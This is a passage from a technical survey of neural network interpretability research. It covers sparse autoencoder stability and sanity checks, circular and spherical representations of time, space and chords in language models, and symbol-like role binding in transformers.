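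Some of the unshared entries are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the closest entry in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Any single run therefore misses some interpretable entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

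The overlap between seeds depends heavily on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, and less overlap as the number of active entries rose. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of entries were stable across seeds with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and almost none with $k = 256$. Six statistics from a single run predicted which entries were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for an entry's frequency alone, so researchers can identify many likely unstable entries without retraining.

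Image networks have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found an average similarity of only about 0.5 between the matched entries of TopK autoencoders on DINOv2. Their remedy requires every entry to be a weighted average of real activations:

$$D = VA, \qquad V_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j V_{ij} = 1 .$$

The rows of $A$ are activation vectors and the rows of $D$ are the dictionary entries. An entry can then no longer move into a region where the network never produces activations. This made the dictionaries about as stable as those of older, less accurate methods, and a slightly relaxed version reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary autoencoders. The 32,000-entry dictionary uses this design.

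This kind of stability removes one objection to the DINOv2 entries but does not prove them correct. The constraint reduces the number of dictionaries each run can learn, and two runs can learn the same mixture of concepts, as in the repeated training runs that Nelson and colleagues studied.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what the unstable entries are. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each entry of one run returned in the others. On average, an entry returned in about 75% of the other runs. Most returned almost always, while a smaller group almost never did. Deleting stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to compensate for unstable entries being active less often.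 Many unstable entries fired on fragments of words or punctuation.

However, the unstable entries of different runs spanned similar subspaces. This resembles the two mixed units that together encoded a ball's position and a lamp's brightness, in that the plane is the same but the axes differ between runs. For such entries, the subspace is reproducible, but the individual directions depend on the random seed.

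### Random networks and random dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders have too many entries for people to inspect, so researchers often use language models to score them. One model writes a description of the inputs that activate an entry, and a model then uses the description to predict which other inputs will activate it. Accurate predictions count as evidence that the entry is interpretable.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores. Even a random network yields entries that fire on a single word, and these are easy to describe. The score fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers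 as its input.

In the trained models, however, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. A high score therefore shows that an entry has a consistent trigger, but the variety of inputs that activate it is better evidence of what training contributed.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from February, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed either the dictionary entries or the encoder weights at random values, or let the entries move only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. On language models, the fully trained autoencoders were barely better:

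| Measure | Trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept in single entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline that came this close on reconstruction and editing is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas a random direction in a layer of this size would have a cosine of about 0.02. When the entries were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. These autoencoders still matched the trained ones at finding given concepts, because among more than 70,000 entries some will fit almost any concept.

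Tests on artificial data give a clearer result because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%, nearly always the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the usual tests but do not conclude that the method fails.

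### Concepts in fragments

The loss treats each patch of an image separately. Shuffling a photograph's patches together with their codes would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not encourage neighbouring patches to share an entry. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows the result on DINOv2, where a single staircase or ceiling splits into several entries, each with holes in the area it should cover.

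Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into two parts. It estimates the first from the surrounding patches alone and uses the second for whatever remains, such as edges and small objects. The loss is lower when neighbouring patches agree in the first part. For each kind of object, they compared the best single entry in the code with a linear probe trained on that object's labels. With TopK, the best entries reached 57.5% of the probe's score in the ordinary autoencoder and 65.4% in Spatial-SAE.

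The improvement makes reconstruction worse, mostly in fine detail. The method also assumes that concepts cover connected areas, and concepts that do so score higher on tests based on object masks. Entries for outlines, which were very important for segmentation, fit this assumption less well. Still, the result weakens the case for treating the 32,000 entries as a count of DINOv2's concepts, since the archetypal constraint doesn't prevent one concept from taking up several entries.

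### Comparison with human concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched entries to properties that people had marked in pictures, such as the colour and pattern of a bird's breast. They allowed up to three entries per property, so a concept split across entries could still count. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matched entries switched on or off with that property.

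For the image-text network CLIP, trained autoencoders passed this test to some degree, while untrained ones scored near zero. Unlike the automatic scores that Heap and colleagues examined, a test with controlled changes can therefore distinguish learned entries from random ones, at least when the autoencoder is the untrained part. On the bird pictures, however, the entries matched the annotations much less well than linear probes on the same activations did. For both CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edited pictures. With more entries to choose from, it is easier to find one that merely correlates with a concept such as stripes.

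Other measures give little guidance on which dictionary to trust. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the automatic interpretability score to images by having one model caption each part of a picture and another predict an entry's activity from the captions. On DINOv2, their autoencoders explained 91% to 99% of the variance, but the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was only 0.06 to 0.43. This score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures. Some of the low values may occur because a caption can leave out the texture that activates an entry. In a study with 16 people, the score agreed moderately with human judgement ($r = 0.62$ over 14 pictures, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87).

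### What a dictionary entry is evidence of

A dictionary entry is direct evidence that a pattern recurs in a network's activations and helps to reconstruct them from a few parts. Further tests are needed to tell whether the pattern is one of the network's concepts. If the entry reappears when training is repeated with new seeds, and turns on or off when a single property of the picture changes, that is good evidence that the network distinguishes that property. If the entry disappears with a new seed, the subspace around it may still be real. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so it is weak evidence of how many concepts the network has.

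The DINOv2 entries for depth cues and for "elsewhere" have passed part of this test, since they respond to specific changes in the picture. DINOv2 learned them without text, so they are also evidence that a network can form such distinctions without words. To get evidence that DINOv2 uses them, researchers would have to remove them and measure the model's own training loss, as in the experiment that shuffled the binding part of its patch vectors.

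Before that, the dictionary is most useful as a source of hypotheses. Few researchers would have thought to label the patches around a rabbit. Now that the category has appeared in the dictionary, they can label those patches in new pictures and train an ordinary probe with the usual controls.

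## Circles, lines and coordinates in language models

Sparse autoencoders led researchers to concepts in language models that need more than one direction to represent. A single direction suits a property such as size, but it would put December and January at opposite ends, although one follows the other. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order in the activations rebuilt from one group, and the months did the same in those from another. Researchers call a curve or surface in activation space a *manifold* when the values of one variable lie on it in order.

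### What the weekday circle does

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They numbered the days and trained a probe to send day $\alpha$ to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their averages over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer's activations from a question about the other day. These models therefore identify the starting day almost entirely from two dimensions. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

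Llama-3.1-8B uses the circle to identify the month in a question, but it does the addition elsewhere instead of by turning the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that for "six months after August" the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same units it uses for ordinary addition, and only then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations into an unrelated addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never named a month.

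Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day moved Mistral's code towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. This suggested that the whole circle represents continuous time, not only the seven points for the weekdays. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by moving Llama-3.1-8B's code around the circle in equal steps. The later layers barely responded near each weekday and changed rapidly in between. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, but clock times shifted the code by at most 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. The researchers could change the hour that the model predicted only by moving the code out of the circle's plane.

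The weekday circle therefore behaves like seven separate states arranged in order. It is less graded than the voicing direction in speech networks, which has usable points between [p] and [b].

### Latitude and longitude from a linear probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. Garg later compared these probes with the spelling of place names. On the largest Llama-2 model, a nonlinear probe raised the $R^2$ for places worldwide only from 0.91 to 0.93, so a weighted sum of activations captures nearly all the location information these probes could find.

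A latitude probe could combine separate directions for countries, just as a dog probe could combine directions for fur, snouts and ears. It would then put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving out the place's country raised this share from 7% to 16%, while guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to get the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position. They considered this weak evidence for a map, because the model could also have directions for larger regions.

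### How word statistics produce a circle

The same shapes appear in many language models, which suggests a common cause in the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a paper from February, traced them to how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. The matrix

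$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance and negative for pairs that do so less often.

Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one fixed vector per word from these pair statistics alone. Earlier work had shown that the eigenvectors of $M$ determine these word vectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only scaled by a constant, its eigenvalue, when multiplied by $M$. Each eigenvector, scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's vector.

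Karkada and colleagues add one assumption, *translation symmetry*: $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval between two months, so January and February are related just as November and December are. Take January, April, July and October, with invented values of 1.2 for a month with itself, 0.2 for months three months apart and −0.4 for months six months apart:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1.2 & 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 & 1.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -0.4 & 0.2 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

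Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines, whatever the values:

| Eigenvector (January, April, July, October) | Shape over the year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Constant | 1.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | Cosine, one cycle | 1.6 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | Sine, one cycle | 1.6 |
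| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Cosine, two cycles | 0.4 |

To check the second row, multiply the first row of $M$ by (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. The constant adds the same number to every month, so it doesn't affect the shape. The other three eigenvectors give these coordinates:

| Month | Cosine | Sine | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.89 | 0 | 0.32 |
| April | 0 | 0.89 | −0.32 |
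| July | −0.89 | 0 | 0.32 |
| October | 0 | −0.89 | −0.32 |

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle in calendar order. The third raises January and July and lowers April and October, which bends the circle into a saddle.

With all twelve months, the waves complete up to six cycles a year. In real text, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as the interval between months grows, which gives slow waves the largest eigenvalues. The circle therefore dominates, and the faster waves add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so their waves complete fractional numbers of cycles and the years form an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model.

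The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date from a curve. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, so a probe with the right weights can recover the year. With $r$ coordinates, the squared error shrinks like $1/r$ for dates and $1/\sqrt r$ for places.

Like the identifiability theorems, this result derives a code from assumptions about the data. But the proof covers only word-embedding models, and its extension to language models relies on the measured agreement.

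### The circle without sentences that name two months

Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They left out May, which is also a verb. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order, so the circle does not come only from sentences that mention two months. The dot products between the months' vectors even came close to the deleted values.

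Their explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year $t$, that affects much of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$ and becomes more frequent around it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ peaks at zero. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of two words, relative to chance, then depends only on $t_i - t_j$. Translation symmetry follows from the hidden variable and no longer needs a separate assumption. The largest eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only the 12 × 12 entries for pairs of months, so with enough seasonal words it hardly matters. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

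### Bach's chords and the night sky

Months have the symmetry of a circle, but other families of words may have different symmetries. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to any finite group of symmetries and to continuous ones such as the rotations of a sphere. The symmetry determines which waves are possible, and their strengths depend on the text.

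The 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales provided a test of a less familiar symmetry. Transposition moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion mirrors the intervals, which exchanges major and minor. If neither changes the statistics, 19 numbers determine the whole co-occurrence matrix instead of 300. Averaging the entries that should be equal gave a matrix that explained most of the variation in the original ($R^2 = 0.822$). None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. In the Bach data, the strongest pair follows the circle of fifths, where C is next to G and G is next to D. The predicted positions matched the measured ones with an average cosine of 0.98.

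In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models on 188 stars, constellations and other objects, using prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to". In all but one model, a linear fit to the other objects located a left-out object on the celestial sphere, with a median error as low as 12° to 21°. They also asked whether word co-occurrence could explain this result.

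Storan and colleagues argue that it can. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, their vectors should consist of spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines. The simplest three reproduce the sphere, and the next five add ripples. Five of the seven models had both sets in the predicted order. In one of them, Mistral Large 2, the objects matched their true positions with an average cosine of 0.92. Word statistics from four stargazing guides gave 0.55. Simulations suggest that matching the model would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind.

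Storan and colleagues chose these four guides from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics correlated with positions in the sky. A Wikipedia extract 130 times as long had no such correlation. The guides show that some human writing contains the sphere, but not that the models learned it from such writing.

### Counting characters to break a line

In these cases, it is mostly unclear what the model does with the shape. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic traced from start to finish how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curved representation when it continues text with a fixed line width, as in old e-mails. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so to predict a line break it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word still fits.

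When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the curve does not lie along a single direction. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would need either very long vectors or very small steps. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay similar in length.

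A sparse dictionary splits this curve among ten entries. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. At most counts two entries are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. As in DINOv2's staircases, one concept is spread across several entries, but here the curve shows how the entries are related.

The model stores the line width on a second curve and compares the two in its attention layers. The principle is easiest to see if both curves are circles. Let a count $i$ have the code $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and a line width $k$ the code $(\cos\omega k, \sin\omega k)$. If an attention head rotates one of them by an angle $\omega\varepsilon$, their dot product becomes

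$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which peaks when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. The real heads do much the same with the more complicated curves. Before the transformation, the best-matching codes for count and width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Inside one of these heads it is close to 1, with the count slightly below the width. One head cannot tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

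Near the output, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the code with two interventions. In the first, removing the six-dimensional subspace made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected other tokens. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. In the second, the current line had 42 characters and the limit was about 50, so the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the average code for 42 with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the count, and they compare these strings to visual illusions.

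The researchers compare the ten entries to place cells because each responds to a limited range of positions. Other entries respond at a certain distance from the end of the line, as boundary cells in animals respond at a certain distance from a wall. The similarity is in how the responses divide up a range. A place cell is a physical neuron, whereas where one entry ends and the next begins depends partly on the dictionary method.

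### A map of the world or of human writing?

A model that receives only text can represent the character count because the count is a property of the text. It is harder to explain how the model could represent cities and stars, which are outside the text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between activations and the world is not enough for representation, because such matches are easy to find. The model must also succeed at a task because of the match. Even then, the activations may match the pattern of word co-occurrence, which in turn matches the world, and the word pattern may better explain what the model does.

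Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with fixed vectors to measure how much of their result word patterns alone could explain. GloVe has one vector per word, so a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Wikipedia2Vec has one vector per Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish places that share a name.

| Vectors | $R^2$ for latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries | $R^2$ for year of death |
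|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 |

The article vectors do nearly as well as Llama-2 on dates. Llama-2 is clearly more precise on places, but most of its advantage over the word vectors comes from finding the right country. Placing every town at the average position of its true country would give an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. A map should also order towns within a country, and even Llama-2 does this poorly. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training, all the probes did worse than always guessing the average position. This is a hard test, since a probe may fail to extrapolate even from a real map, and much larger models might do better.

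Word statistics and the world partly overlap as explanations. People mention Lyon and Grenoble together partly because the cities are close, so the statistics contain real geography. It is more useful to ask whether a model can use its internal representation as a map, including for places nobody has written about.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested this with a small transformer and no human writing. The training data identified 5,075 real cities by arbitrary numbers and gave only the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. After training on seven kinds of question, the transformer had developed a recognisable world map without receiving any coordinates. Park then added Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Further training on angles taught the transformer to use the new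 cities in other kinds of question, but training on distances did not. Thus even a representation learned purely from geometry does not automatically give a new city a place on the map that every task can use.

Interventions can test the same thing in models trained on ordinary text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted a model's activations along spatial directions and checked whether its answers about the positions of objects changed to match. The answers did so in 74.3% of cases, including every test of "above", "below" and "left" but only 5 of 100 tests of "behind". A comparable test for cities would edit the activations to place Lyon in Portugal. If the model used a map, its answers about distances, directions and neighbouring towns should change consistently, while its knowledge of Lyon's food and history should stay the same. A model that relied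 on word associations might start to describe Lyon as Portuguese.

Finding a map that a model uses would not fully explain its behaviour. One study reconstructed a street map from the routes of a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan, and concluded that the model was far from having learned the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) later reported that the same model contains a highly faithful map, and that interventions on its internal representation of the current intersection confirm that it uses the map to choose legal moves. The incoherent routes may therefore come from how the model locates itself on the map rather than from errors in the map.

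## Roles, names and symbol-like structure in language models

A code for cities or dates has to keep the items apart and in order. A code for sentences must also record which word fills which role, because the meaning depends on it. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" as the sum of three word vectors, "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. Image networks face the same binding problem when they have to link each patch to the right object.

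### Multiplying each word by its role

Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990 called the *tensor product representation*. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f_i$, and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector $r_i$. The product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is a table of every number in $f_i$ multiplied by every number in $r_i$. Adding up the tables for all the words gives the code for the sentence.

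The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example can leave it out. Let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). "Cats chase dogs" then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

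The left column is the sum of the word vectors, (3, 4), in both cases. Only the right column differs between the sentences. Multiplying each row by the subject vector (1, 1), adding, and halving the result gives the subject, which is (2, 1), or "cats", in the first table and (1, 3), or "dogs", in the second. A similar calculation recovers every word exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

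A layer of a network holds a list of numbers rather than a table. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August, therefore add a matrix $W$, which turns the table into a vector of the right length, and an offset $b$:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b .$$

Every number in $h$ can now depend on every word, so the structure is no longer visible in the list.

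### Replacing a network's encoding with an equation

To test whether networks learn such codes without being designed to, McCoy and colleagues choose a set of fillers and roles and fit their vectors, along with $W$ and $b$, so that the equation reproduces a network's activations as closely as possible. They then replace the activations with the equation's output and check whether the remaining layers still produce the right answer.

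The equation passes this test only with some choices of roles. For ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of up to six letters, it worked on at least 99.98% of test lists when each role gave a letter's position from both ends. It did poorly when the roles counted only from the left, or when all letters shared one role. A scheme with 729 roles, based on the neighbouring letters, had more adjustable parameters than the scheme with 21 two-ended positions but did worse, so the number of parameters does not explain the success.

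The researchers then examined the vector at the full stop in seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. The full stop is the first point at which such a model has processed the whole sentence. A separate network learned to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it made no errors, whether it received the model's vector or the equation's output with subject, verb and object as the roles.

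With more varied sentences, reconstruction was better from the equation than from the real vectors (96% versus 71% in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI). McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the real vectors are a noisy version of an exact symbolic structure. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the equation receives the exact words and positions as input, whereas the language model may have lost some of them by the full stop. Roles based on word position also fitted these vectors much better than grammatical roles, so the vector at the full stop seems to preserve mainly word order.

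This experiment does not show that the language models use the code, because a new network did the reconstructing. For GPT-OSS, the researchers replaced the model's own vectors for the problem with reconstructed ones, at every token and in every layer. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence, such as making it passive. GPT-OSS solved them almost as well as before, with the largest drop, 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. The fit was best when the roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object", and each token's vector combined the pairs for that token and all earlier ones.

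### Moving an adjective from object to subject

Since the code is a sum, moving a word to another role takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}) .$$

After this edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS should continue as if it had received "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When its task was to put sentences into the present tense, it did this for 98.0% of the adjectives moved. Moving a relative clause is harder because a verb may have to change from singular to plural, but that worked in 95.8% of cases. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit, across all six tasks, was 90.3%.

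Editing the vector at a word's position was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Changing a word's role also required edits to the vectors at other positions, so information about structure is more spread out than information about identity. Edits that followed word order but ignored grammar mostly failed. GPT-OSS therefore relies on more than word order when it rewrites sentences, although word order was most of what the full stops preserved.

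A network could have an unrelated vector for each pairing, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting the equation without some pairings, such as the letter C in third place. If the pairings were unrelated, the equation would place the $n$ unfamiliar items correctly only by chance, with probability $1/n!$, or one in six for three items. It did clearly better than that on all the networks except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one of the small letter networks.

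This test concerns the form of the code, because the pairings were not withheld from the networks themselves. Earlier studies found that networks often fail on pairings that are new to them. For instance, a network that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when the word appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop an orderly code only for the combinations that occur in its training.

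### Squares as roles in Othello-GPT

The board in Othello-GPT is a test case in which researchers know the correct structure. Earlier linear probes had a separate direction for each of the three states of each square, or 192 directions for 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) treats the squares as roles and the states ("mine", "yours" and "empty") as fillers. The resulting probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probes' parameters, and edits based on it changed the predicted moves with almost no errors.

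Much of that saving is automatic, because three probabilities that sum to one need only two scores per square. Beyond this, the probe modestly reduced the squares from 64 dimensions to 52. The arrangement of the square vectors is more informative. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24%. So the probe recovers some of the board's geometry from the network itself. Lee and colleagues claim only that Othello-GPT's directions have this shared structure, not that it computes with tensor products.

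### Alice, Beth and Eve

In a prompt such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", the roles depend on relations the model has just been given. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 open models on 14 kinds of relation, including family trees, age comparisons and interactions between biological molecules. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could generally infer unstated relations, such as that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They still could when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

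To find out how the models store such relations, the researchers combined activations from different prompts into what they call a mosaic:

1. Give the model the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol, and record its activations at every token and layer.
2. Do the same with "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona".
3. In the first recording, replace the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve".
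4. Hold this mosaic fixed and ask the model who Eve's mother is.

After the transplant, the models treated Alice as Eve's mother. This is the expected result if they had attached Eve's name to an abstract role, because the transplanted name would then take over Beth's role. If they had instead stored "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, the transplant would have carried that property along and the answer would have been Daisy.

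The models also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second clause of the mosaic still contained "Beth". A code for word positions cannot explain this, because it would amount to "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", which does not connect Eve with Carol. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models represent the family as three nameless members joined by two links, with the names attached separately. The transplant attached Eve's name to the middle member.

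The attachment is a simple sum. For a name $n$ in role $s$, the activation at the name is approximately

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s) .$$

To test this, the researchers used two prompts that put the same name in different roles. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the name and leaves a role-swap vector. In a new prompt with other names, they added this vector to one name's activation and subtracted it from another's, and the models answered as if the two people had exchanged roles. The result held for most relations and models. The procedure is the same as for the voicing vector in speech networks.

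### Links stored in pairs

A model could store family relationships in two ways. It could give each person a position in a single coordinate system and update these positions with each new relationship, much as an animal can track its location by adding up its movements. Or it could store only the individual relationships and combine them when a question requires it.

Qin and colleagues tested these possibilities with the prompt "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", in which Carol is Alice's sister. They transplanted the activations from the second clause of this prompt into the original prompt, where Beth is Alice's daughter. If the activations encoded Carol's position in the whole family, the model should still treat her as Alice's sister, but if they encoded only her link to Beth, it should treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

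The answers generally matched the granddaughter, so the models mostly store pairs and combine them when asked. But for some questions about families, the answers shifted towards the relation in the transplanted prompt, so the models sometimes also use a code that accumulates earlier relations. Each prompt had only three people and two links, so the experiments cannot show how well the method works for a large family.

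The links between names and roles can even contradict each other. A transformer's attention retrieves earlier information through pairs of vectors. In each pair, the *key* determines whether the information is relevant, and the *value* contains what the model retrieves. Some pairs lead from a name to a role, and others from a role to a name. The researchers replaced the values that lead from Alice's role to her name with values from the prompt about Daisy. The models still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but now answered that Beth's mother was Daisy. No single family tree fits both answers, so the models were not retrieving both from one stored statement that Alice is Beth's mother.

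### Adding or multiplying

McCoy and colleagues multiply words and roles, while Qin and colleagues add them. A sum seems to bring the binding problem back, because

$$(\text{cats} + \text{subject}) + (\text{dogs} + \text{object}) = (\text{dogs} + \text{subject}) + (\text{cats} + \text{object}) .$$

Addition works for Alice and Beth because each name has its own token, so the two sums stay in separate vectors. At a full stop, one vector has to hold the whole sentence, so a plain sum there would mix up the cats and the dogs.

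For a single filler and role, adding their vectors is a special case of multiplying them. If every filler and role vector has one extra entry equal to 1, their product table contains both original vectors unchanged, and $W$ can add them. McCoy and colleagues point out that their equation also covers all the major schemes for encoding symbols in vectors, so a good fit does not show which scheme a network has learned.

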